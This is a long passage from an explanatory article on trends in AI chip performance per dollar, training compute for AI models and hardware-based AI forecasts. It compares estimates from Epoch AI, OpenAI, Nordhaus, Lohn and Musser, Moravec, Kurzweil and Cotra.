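The average dollar bought about 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100 (139.8 ÷ 60.12). The TPU v6e offered far more performance per dollar on paper, but it accounted for less than 3% of spending, so it hardly affects the average.

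A weighted average can also rise when buyers switch chips, even if no chip improves. The H20, a weakened chip that NVIDIA made for China under US export rules, scored only 0.32 but accounted for about a tenth of all spending in late 2024. The United States banned its export in April 2025, and sales soon nearly stopped. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the average rose 2.19-fold. Without the H20 it would have risen 2.03-fold, so a small part of the apparent progress came from the H20 leaving the market.

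### Operations times bits

Epoch AI measures performance as the US export rules do, by multiplying peak operations per second by the number of bits. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so lowering the precision alone usually leaves the score unchanged. The H100 scores 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second. Dividing that by $26,000 gives about 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar. Multiplying by 2.32 gives 1.4 × 10¹², which matches Epoch AI's published figure for the end of 2025.

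The GB300, like the B300, runs more than twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, and the measure reflects this. Epoch AI puts the GB300's performance at roughly 200 times that of the P100 of 2016. The P100 scores 304 (19 TFLOP/s × 16 bits), so the GB300 must score about 60,000. That matches its dense 4-bit peak (15,000 TFLOP/s × 4 bits). At 8 or 16 bits it would score only about 40,000.

The GB300's score has a large effect on the growth rate because it accounted for more than half of all spending in late 2025. With the GB300 scored at 40,000, a line fitted to the published table rises 40% a year instead of 49%. Only software that runs at 4 bits can use the extra 4-bit speed, so the 49% rate suits buyers who can work at that precision, and 40% is a better estimate for everyone else.

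The measure also leaves out the savings from lower precision. A developer who moves a model from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gets about twice as many operations from the same chip for the same money.

### Three growth rates from one table

The same calculation for the first quarter of 2023 gives 0.92. From then to the last quarter of 2025 is 2.75 years, so the endpoint rate is

(2.32 ÷ 0.92)^(1/2.75) − 1 = 40% a year.

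A line fitted to the logarithms of all 12 quarters gives 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Comparing whole years gives a third figure, an average of 53% a year. Chips bought in 2024 were 23% better value than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 were 91% better value than those bought in 2024.

The rates differ because nearly all the growth came in one year. The average was still 0.98 in the second quarter of 2024. It rose from 1.03 in the third quarter to 2.27 a year later, as Blackwell chips went from zero to 72% of spending, and then rose only 2% in the final quarter. When a series is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, the fitted line is steeper than a line joining the first and last points.

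The data contain only one big burst, so a forecast depends on how often such bursts happen. A 2.2-fold gain every two years averages 48% a year, but the same gain every three years averages 30%. Not every new generation brings a gain that large. In early 2023 the H100 offered only 27% more performance per dollar than the A100, the chip it replaced. It was 3.2 times as powerful, but at Epoch AI's prices it cost about 2.5 times as much. NVIDIA was selling it during a reported shortage and could capture much of the improvement by charging a higher price.

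The burst made better performance per dollar a larger source of growth in computing power than higher spending. In the year to the end of 2024, the total performance of the chips sold per quarter rose 3.6-fold, as spending rose 2.5-fold and performance per dollar rose 1.4-fold. Over the next year, the total rose 2.8-fold, with spending up 1.6-fold and performance per dollar up 1.8-fold.

### Other estimates

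The 49% rate is now the headline figure for chips on Epoch AI's dashboard, *Trends in AI*, which earlier showed 37% a year. For the 37% figure, Epoch AI tracked the leading data-center GPUs and priced each one at one-eighth of a complete eight-GPU server when the chip was released, so the price included a share of the server and its internal connections. It adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry.

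Del Sozzo and colleagues hold the precision fixed and use only NVIDIA's data-center GPUs. They found growth of 41% a year at 16 bits and 31% at 32 bits. Their prices are not adjusted for inflation, which makes progress look slower, because a 2025 dollar is worth less than a 2007 one. With inflation of 2.5% a year, the 16-bit rate would be about 44%. For the best GPU of each year, dividing the growth factors of performance and price gives

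1.687 ÷ 1.227 = 1.375,

or about 37% a year, the same as Epoch AI's earlier figure for leading GPUs. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, since Del Sozzo and colleagues took some of their prices from Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covered 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33% a year. Earlier estimates had ranged from a doubling every 1.5 years to one every 4.4, partly because they relied on small datasets. Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024) later found a slower rate using Epoch AI's wider hardware database.

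Growth was faster, at 40% a year, for the 26 GPUs in that study which researchers had used to train notable models. Epoch AI suspected this was partly because laboratories chose better GPUs over time, and considered 33% the more reliable measure of hardware progress. The same effect can influence sales-weighted figures, since they depend on what buyers choose.

Many general readers will see Our World in Data's chart *GPU computational performance per dollar*, which plots 32-bit peak performance per 2024 dollar for chips designed for machine learning or used to train models with over a billion parameters. Fixing the precision at 32 bits keeps the line consistent, but developers now train mostly at lower precision, where chips have improved faster. In the data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, the growth rate is about 10 percentage points lower at 32 bits than at 16.

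Our World in Data adjusts for inflation with the US consumer price index, because no index of AI prices exists. The adjusted figures therefore show the price of computing power relative to other goods.

| Estimate | Growth per year | Performance measure | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | 49% | operations × bits | estimated chip price, constant dollars |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | 41% | 16-bit peak | release price, current dollars |
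| Epoch AI, earlier dashboard | 37% | leading GPUs | share of server price, constant dollars |
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | 33% | 32-bit peak | price of each GPU model |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | 31% | 32-bit peak | release price, current dollars |

Together, the longer series support an estimate of roughly 30% to 45% growth a year at a fixed precision. The 49% figure is higher mainly because it covers a short period with one large burst of growth and counts the GB300's extra 4-bit speed.

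### Where the prices come from

Prices are the least reliable numbers in all these charts. NVIDIA doesn't usually publish list prices for its top chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues dropped about a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar analysis because they couldn't find reliable prices.

Reported prices vary even for the H100, which has some of the best price evidence. Epoch AI's *Methodology* collects prices from $20,000 to $40,000, some for the chip alone and some possibly for a share of a server. Jensen Huang said NVIDIA had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. But Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at $126 billion, which would make the average over $30,000. For its chart, Epoch AI used $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025.

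Epoch AI estimates the GB300's price at $38,000 to $49,000. Apple reportedly paid up to $4 million for a rack of 72, or $55,000 per GPU, though that price includes networking and other equipment. Across Epoch's price range, the endpoint growth rate varies from 36% to 43% a year. The published 90% interval probably leaves out this price uncertainty, because the calculation uses one representative price for each chip.

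The prices also affect the estimates of how many chips NVIDIA sold. NVIDIA reports revenue but rarely unit sales, so Epoch AI divides the revenue by an assumed price. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a bug that made its NVIDIA model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which lowered the estimated number of chips. An overly high price makes each dollar appear to buy less performance, but it doesn't change the estimate of spending, which comes from revenue. If every price were too high by the same percentage, performance per dollar would still grow at the same rate.

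A higher price may partly pay for something that peak performance doesn't measure, such as memory. The GB300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory per GPU than the GB200. At $15 a gigabyte, the extra memory costs NVIDIA $1,500 and, at a gross margin of 75%, adds $6,000 to the price. This makes the GB300 look like worse value on the chart, although the extra memory lets it run larger models and serve more users.

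Google and Amazon did not sell their chips to outsiders during the period, so Epoch AI uses what they paid their manufacturing partners. For TPUs, that is an estimate of the production cost plus the profit margin of Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. NVIDIA's prices include its own, much larger margin. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. At that price it would score about 9 on the scale above, well ahead of the TPU v6e at 5.88, though adding even a modest supplier's margin could reverse the order. The TPU's advantage is real for Google, but it is weak evidence of which chip is cheaper to produce.

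These chips have little effect on the trend. Doubling the prices of the TPU v6e and Trainium2 would lower the late-2025 average only from 2.32 to 2.22. Counting just NVIDIA's A100, H100, H200, GB200 and GB300 raises the endpoint growth rate from 40% to 46%. The effect could grow from 2026, when Google started selling TPUs to outside customers. Epoch AI plans to include those customers' prices in the cost figures of *AI Chip Sales*. If the chart uses the new figures, a TPU could appear to offer less for the money even though the chip hasn't changed.

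The price of a chip leaves out the cost of servers, networks, buildings and electricity. A data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, or 2.2 kilowatts for each 1,100-watt B300. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, running a B300 at full power all year would use about $1,500 of electricity, compared with a chip price of around $40,000. Including electricity would probably make performance per dollar grow slightly faster, since NVIDIA's performance per watt has improved faster than its performance per dollar. Leaving out buildings and networks overstates performance per dollar, but affects its growth less, unless their share of the total cost changes.

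### Nordhaus's long series

Economists charted the cost of computing long before AI chips existed. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) compares 253 devices, from hand calculation and the abacus to the personal computers of 2006. It measures their speed relative to a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. The VAX-11/780, the textbook chart's reference machine, is about 150 million times as fast as that person.

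No single test suits both an adding machine and a PC, so Nordhaus linked several. He used addition times for the earliest devices, formulas based on memory and calculation speed for the first computers, and benchmarks such as SPEC for modern ones. To check whether errors had built up across the links, a colleague had a 1.7-GHz Dell perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this direct measure, the Dell was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion times on the linked index. The two figures are close for an index built from several tests, though the check covers only simple arithmetic.

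After inflation, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Almost all of the fall came after a break in the trend around 1944. Nordhaus reports declines of 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after that, but these are logarithmic rates, the slope of the line on a logarithmic axis. To compare them with the other rates here, they need converting:

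e^0.37 − 1 = 45% and e^0.64 − 1 = 90%.

So performance per dollar grew about 45% a year until 1980 and 90% a year from then to 2006. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for AI chips is close to the earlier pace and far below the later one. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, took newer kinds of chip and cloud computing into account and also concluded that progress had slowed, with the cost of computation still falling rapidly but more slowly since the mid-2010s.

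The comparison with AI chips is loose because the prices cover different things. Nordhaus spread the price of a whole machine over its working life, with interest and depreciation, and added operating costs. In late 2005 a Dell PC cost $809, including $218 for the processor. The rest was for disks, ports, software and assembly, which Nordhaus thought were getting cheaper more slowly than the processor. A price series for processors alone would therefore probably have fallen faster, widening the gap between the PC era and today's AI chips.

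## Charts of the compute used to train AI models

Each point in a chart of training compute is an AI model, whereas points in the earlier charts were usually machines or chips. A point's height shows the total computation used to train the model. Bigger budgets and better chips both raise that total, so these lines are much steeper than the ones for hardware. The peak 16-bit performance of NVIDIA's best GPUs grew 69% a year, while the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold (400%) a year since 2020.

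### The main charts

The best-known early chart is in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). It covers 15 systems, including AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold between those two, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI calculated that the rise would have been only sevenfold at the pace of Moore's law.

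The chart, titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, shows only systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. Some very influential work used little compute. Training the original 2017 transformer, the design behind modern language models, took about as much as training a translation model from 2014. The chart is therefore a poor guide to how much compute important research needs.

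In 2019 OpenAI added systems going back to 1959 to its chart. The compute used to train them doubled about every two years until 2012, and this trend changed little during the periods when enthusiasm for AI collapsed.

Sevilla and colleagues (2022) gathered much more data for *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*. Each of their 123 systems had to advance the state of the art and be notable in some way, for example by having over 1,000 citations. The researchers used their own judgment for systems released since 2020, which had had little time to collect citations. They found that training compute grew slowly until about 2010 and much faster once deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) took off. They also saw a separate group of very large models from late 2015 onward, mostly from big companies, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of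 the time.

Epoch AI had tripled the number of estimates by 2024. Its latest figure, from November 2026, covers language models that were among the five largest when they came out.

| Chart | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2018) | 15 | 2012–2018 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
| OpenAI (2019), older systems | 10 | 1959–2012 | 1.4 times | about 2 years |
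| Sevilla and colleagues, early systems | 19 | 1952–2010 | 1.5 times | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular models | 72 | 2010–2022 | 4.3 times | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) |
| Sevilla and colleagues, very large models | 16 | 2015–2022 | 2.3 times | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) |
| Epoch AI (2024), notable models | 333 | 2010–2024 | 4.1 times | 5.9 months (5.5–6.4) |
| Epoch AI (2026), top five language models | | 2020–2026 | 5 times | 5.2 months (4.6–6.0) |

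The ranges are 95% intervals for Sevilla and colleagues and 90% intervals for Epoch AI. Sevilla and colleagues calculated theirs by refitting the line to 1,000 random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 to allow for errors in the estimates.

The growth rate for the very large models is the least certain. Sevilla and colleagues picked the group by looking at the chart, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their picks. Moving the threshold changed the doubling time only slightly, from 10.3 to 11.6 months, but they said they weren't confident that these models were a separate category.

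### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. There are two main methods.

One is to count the operations. For each token of training text, a language model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again. Epoch AI's *Estimation* therefore gives the formula

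training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Some newer models use only part of the network for each token, so only the active parameters count toward the total.

The other method starts from the hardware:

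training compute ≈ chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilization.

Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50% of the hardware's peak.

AlexNet's developers published enough detail for both. They trained it for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak of 1.58 TFLOP/s. OpenAI assumed 33% utilization, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 5.5 × 86,400 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations.

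The developers also reported going through 1.2 million images 90 times, and the network needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image:

1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 × 0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The factor of 2 is for counting each multiplication and addition separately, and the factor of 3 is for including the extra work of adjusting the network. The two methods agreed less closely for a program that searched automatically for good network designs, where OpenAI's hardware estimate was 40% higher than its count of operations. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

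Estimates for recent models can be much less accurate. Epoch AI labels each estimate "Confident" (probably within a factor of 3), "Likely" (a factor of 10) or "Speculative" (a factor of 31). It labels its GPT-4 figure, 2 × 10²⁵ operations, "Speculative" because the figure is based on secondhand reports about the chips and the training time. The true number could be anywhere from 6 × 10²³, only twice GPT-3's, to 6 × 10²⁶.

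When even secondhand reports are missing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Those estimates can't serve as evidence that more compute produces better scores, and Epoch AI tells users to exclude them from any such analysis.

A single bad estimate hardly affects a line fitted to dozens of models. An error that all the newest models share is more serious. If their compute were really a third of the estimates, fivefold annual growth over six years would shrink to roughly

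5 ÷ 3^(1/6) = 4.2 times a year.

### Why the 3.4-month doubling time didn't last

The early trend soon ended. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had used three years earlier.

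AlphaGo Zero is an odd endpoint for a trend because most of its compute went into simulating games to produce training data. One rough estimate puts its cost at $35 million, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3. Ending a trend line of record-setting models at AlphaGo Zero makes growth look too fast, and starting one there makes it look too slow. Epoch AI measured the effect on models that were among the ten largest when they came out. Since 2018, their compute has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year without AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master, and 3.3 a year with them. Over five years, those rates produce increases of 1,300-fold and 390-fold. For the whole period from 2010 to 2024, compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year with or without the two models.

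OpenAI measured the growth over its five-year period about right, despite using only 15 systems. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to 31 systems from the same period and found a similar doubling time of 3.7 months. But their 95% interval ran from 2.8 to 6.2 months, so even with twice as many systems, they couldn't rule out the 5.7-month doubling time they found for the full decade.

In the dataset of Sevilla and colleagues, compute doubled every 5.7 months over the whole period. When the data is split at the end of 2017, the doubling time is shorter in both parts, at 3.7 months before the split and 4.5 months after it. This is possible because the second trend line starts about 20 times lower than the first one ends. The first line ends among the AlphaGo models, while the later sample contains many smaller ones. Quoting the two slopes without mentioning the drop between them makes growth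 look faster than it was.

The starting date also affects the current figure. If the trend line for language models starts in mid-2017, just after the transformer was invented, it rises by a factor of 9.5 a year. Language models were then small compared with the biggest AI systems, and they caught up around 2020. Epoch AI found that the ten largest language models grew by a factor of 5.0 a year after mid-2020, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

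Epoch AI found that date by trying many possible breaks and keeping the one that fit best. But the break looks real, since a line with a bend fit better than a straight one in 98% of resamples. The growth rate after the break is less certain. It comes out at 6.7 times a year if the line is allowed to jump at the break as well as bend.

The growth rate since 2010 barely depends on how many of the largest models are included. It is between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year for any number from 5 to 20. The definition of a large model matters more, and under the 2022 study's threshold the same data give a rate of only 3.7 times a year.

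Another way to test the rates is to project forward from GPT-3 (May 2020, 3 × 10²³ operations) to two later models. One of them is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Growth per year | GPT-4, March 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 11.5 times (OpenAI's 2018 rate) | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| Epoch AI's estimate of actual compute | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

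The training compute of both GPT-4 and Grok 4 falls between the projections for growth of 4 and 5 times a year. Grok 4 is the better test because it came out a year after Epoch AI recommended that range, whereas GPT-4 was already in the data. A projection at OpenAI's 2018 growth rate is about 160 times too high for Grok 4.

### How much comes from spending and how much from hardware

According to Epoch AI, the cost of training runs has been growing 3.5 times a year and the performance per dollar of AI chips 1.49 times. Together they give

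3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2 times a year,

close to the measured fivefold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, hardware supplies

ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5.2 = 24%

of the growth, or about a quarter, and higher spending supplies the rest.

The compute trend starts in 2020, though, while the 1.49 figure is a sales-weighted average that starts in 2023 and depends heavily on one generation of chips. The longer price-performance series, at 30% to 45% a year, would put hardware's share between 16% and 23%. The units also differ. Epoch AI's compute estimates count every operation equally, so a switch to lower precision can raise them at no extra cost, and the 1.49 figure doesn't include that gain.

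The growth rate of training costs is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated that costs grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year from 2009 to 2022. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier and colleagues found a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If costs grew by a factor of only 2.4 a year while compute grew fivefold, each dollar would have had to buy about twice as much compute every year. No price-performance series for AI chips shows gains that fast over a long period, so the two rates probably describe different sets of models and years. Cottier and colleagues also found that chips and staff were the largest costs for models such as GPT-4, while energy was only 2% to 6% of the total.

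Epoch AI has also split the growth without using prices. It looked at 63 models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest at the time:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | about 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 times | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | about 27% |

The 27% for faster chips is close to the 24% above but measures something different. If a new chip is twice as fast and costs twice as much, the whole gain counts as hardware in this table and as spending in the split by cost.

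Longer training runs can't keep contributing a third of the growth in compute. If run length grows by a factor of 1.53 a year, a four-day run in 2018 becomes a four-month run in 2026 and a run of nearly two years by 2030. By then the chips and methods would be out of date before training finished. Epoch AI thinks runs could stop getting longer around 2027. Unless developers added chips faster to compensate, growth in compute would fall from the factor of 4.2 a year measured for these models to about 2.7.

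### Lohn and Musser's cost limit

OpenAI had warned in 2018 that cost would eventually limit the trend. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calculated when that would happen. At the prices Google then charged for renting TPUs, one petaFLOP/s-day (the work a machine does in a day at one petaFLOP/s) cost about $450. OpenAI's trend implied that by the end of 2021 a model would be trained with just over a million petaFLOP/s-days, at a cost of more than $450 million. On the same trend, a single training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than annual US GDP by June 2026.

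Cheaper computing hardly changes those dates. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would overtake US output by May 2027. When compute grows 11.5 times a year, a tenfold fall in price delays the crossover by only 11 months.

Lohn and Musser also saw obstacles in the supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating thousands of them. They estimated that a model on the trend line in December 2025 would need every AI chip in every data center for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

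Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling in training compute had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but their own numbers imply slower growth. A 600,000-fold increase over the 92 months from AlexNet to GPT-3 is a doubling every 4.8 months. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days, while the 3.4-month trend would have put it at 20,000.

So the forecast was right about the trend it addressed, but the broader conclusion, that future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, has proved less accurate. The largest known training run grew about 1,700-fold in the five years after GPT-3. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, again argued that growth was slowing, because a line with a bend fitted the largest models better than a straight one. Epoch AI found a similar bend around 2018. But compute still grew four- to fivefold a year after the bend,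 for long enough to produce Grok 4.

Training costs rose much more slowly than the old trend implied. Poleg, a writer who charts Epoch AI's data, puts the most expensive known run at hundreds of millions of dollars as of July 2026, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. The top cost has therefore grown about 2 times a year since March 2023, well below the 3.5 times a year on Epoch AI's dashboard. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although fivefold annual growth would have produced a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by that July. Developers may have trained bigger models without revealing enough for an estimate, or the growth of final training runs may have slowed, and a rate averaged over six years can't show which.

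A shortage of money or machines is unlikely to explain a pause. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 35% utilization, it could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, eight times the number used to train Grok 4.

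Developers may have found better uses for the chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using a lot of compute for experiments that compare training methods before committing to a long run. Charts of training compute leave those experiments out. If the experiments take up a growing share of total compute, the charts understate how fast developers' overall use is rising.

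Lohn and Musser's argument still applies at the slower rate, but with later dates. If costs grew by a factor of 3.5 each year, a run that cost $500 million in 2026 would cost $1 trillion about six years later. Chip supply could limit growth sooner. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If training compute grows fivefold each year and runs get 1.53 times longer, each year's largest run needs about 3.3 times as much computing power as the last, so the largest runs would take a rising share of new chips.

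Construction time is another constraint. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a laboratory investing less than $30 million can rent GPUs almost immediately, and one investing up to $1 billion can buy them in about six months. A $3 billion investment requires building a data center, which takes one to two years, and an investment of $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years.

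## How hardware charts are used to forecast AI

Forecasters turn hardware charts into dates for AI with a short argument. They extend a line, multiply it by expected growth in spending and in the efficiency of algorithms, and find when the total reaches a level they think is enough for some ability. As a formula,

years to go = ln(threshold ÷ present level) ÷ ln(hardware × spending × algorithms),

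where the last three terms are yearly growth factors, such as 1.37 for 37% growth.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Past hardware growth | measured, about 30% to 45% a year per dollar at a fixed precision |
| Future hardware growth | assumed |
| Spending | estimated for past training runs, assumed for future ones |
| Algorithms | estimated indirectly, from how much less computation a given result needs each year |
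| Threshold | assumed |

The choice of line alone can move a date by more than a decade:

| Line | Growth per year | Years for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leading GPUs, performance per dollar | 37% | 22 |
| AI chips weighted by sales, performance per dollar | 49% | 17 |
| NVIDIA's chart, peak speed per chip in changing number formats | 139% | 8 |
| Training compute of leading language models | 400% (fivefold) | 4.3 |

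NVIDIA's line, which is behind Huang's law, doesn't measure performance per dollar. Using it in place of the 37% line would make a forecast date about 14 years earlier. Training compute already includes the effects of better chips and higher spending, so multiplying it by either would count that effect twice.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and the $1,000 brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec plotted how many million instructions per second (MIPS) $1,000 would buy, using 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. The points curve upward on a logarithmic scale because growth sped up. A thousandfold gain once took 20 years, or 41% growth a year, but by the 1990s it took 10 years, or a doubling every year. Nordhaus's later series shows similar growth of 90% a year after 1980.

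Moravec based the threshold on the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take 100 million MIPS. As a check, Moravec noted that the chess computer Deep Blue had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that figure, when it beat Garry Kasparov. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. The check is weak because nobody had an independent reason to expect a thirtieth rather than a third.

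Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, so reaching that speed by 2030 required growth of only 58% a year. Doubling every year would have reached it by 2017.

The hardware has roughly kept to this schedule. Grace (2015) found that computing cost about $3 per billion floating-point operations a second, while Moravec's line implied about $1. At Grace's conversion rate, 100 million MIPS is about 43 TFLOP/s. An H100 at $26,000 provides 38 TFLOP/s per $1,000 at 16-bit precision. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) estimates that owning an H100's worth of computing costs $20,000 in 2026, which is 49 TFLOP/s per $1,000.

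That comparison is generous, because an H100 is a specialized chip and Moravec's threshold was for a general-purpose computer, which he thought might need ten or more times the resources. He also estimated that a brain holds 100,000 gigabytes. On Dean's figures, NVIDIA's B200 has 192 gigabytes and costs $50,000 to own, so $1,000 pays for about 4 gigabytes. Slower kinds of memory are much cheaper, but a program that needed all 100,000 gigabytes at full speed would require far more than $1,000 of hardware.

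The $1,000 price is questionable too. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* points out that a $1,000 brain working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost 16 cents an hour, while its work could earn several hundred times as much. Employers would pay far more than $1,000 for such a machine, and using a higher price makes the forecast date more than a decade earlier. Grace calculated that hardware matching a person who costs $100 an hour had become cheaper than the person by about 2009. No robot revolution followed, so either the threshold was too low or software mattered more than the argument allowed.

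By 2009 Moravec had pushed the forecast back to 20 to 30 years from then, apparently because costs seemed to be falling more slowly, though AI Impacts knew of no evidence that they were.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar comparison in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), with a threshold 200 times as high. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020. In 2025, $1,000 worth of an H100 was about 500 times too slow. Even at 4-bit precision, $1,000 worth of a GB300 was 50 to 65 times too slow. At 37% to 49% growth a year, closing the 500-fold gap would take another 16 to 20 years. Kurzweil forecast human-level AI for 2029, which could still prove right even though his hardware estimate was wrong.

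### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil asked what it would cost to run a humanlike AI. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train one. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the threshold as

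training compute = computation per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points.

Cotra set the first term at 10¹⁶ operations, ten times her central estimate for the brain. The number of data points grows with the model's size. The middle term, the "horizon length", is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It could be a second for predicting the next word, or years for learning to run a long project. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

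She therefore used several thresholds, each with a weight. Epoch AI summarizes them as follows:

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
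| Neural network, horizon of weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

For the other side of the calculation, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years (32% growth a year in compute per dollar). Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. The result was an 8% chance of affordable transformative AI before 2030 and a median date of 2052.

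A much simpler calculation comes close to that median. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020, so the most heavily weighted anchor was 10¹¹ times higher. With 30% a year for algorithms, the combined growth factor is 1.32 × 1.41 × 1.30 = 2.4, and ln(10¹¹) ÷ ln 2.4 is about 29 years, which gives 2049. Changing the inputs changes the date a great deal:

| Inputs | Growth factor per year | Date |
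|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 2.4 | 2049 |
| Algorithms improve 68% a year | 3.1 | 2042 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 5.6 | 2035 |
| Later estimates for all the inputs | 10.7 | 2031 |

The 68% comes from the study Cotra mainly relied on, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, had halved every 16 months. Cotra used a slower rate because researchers could work directly on that one narrow task, but they can't do the same for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She wrote in the report that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component.

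The adjustment went in the wrong direction. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, cites John Crox's comparison of the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had been nearly right about spending and compute per dollar, but algorithms had improved by about 200% a year, not 30%. Her estimate was too low, according to the review, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few gains left, while efficiency improves faster on harder tasks. Putting Epoch AI's numbers into a later version of the model gave 2030, close to the 2031 in the table.

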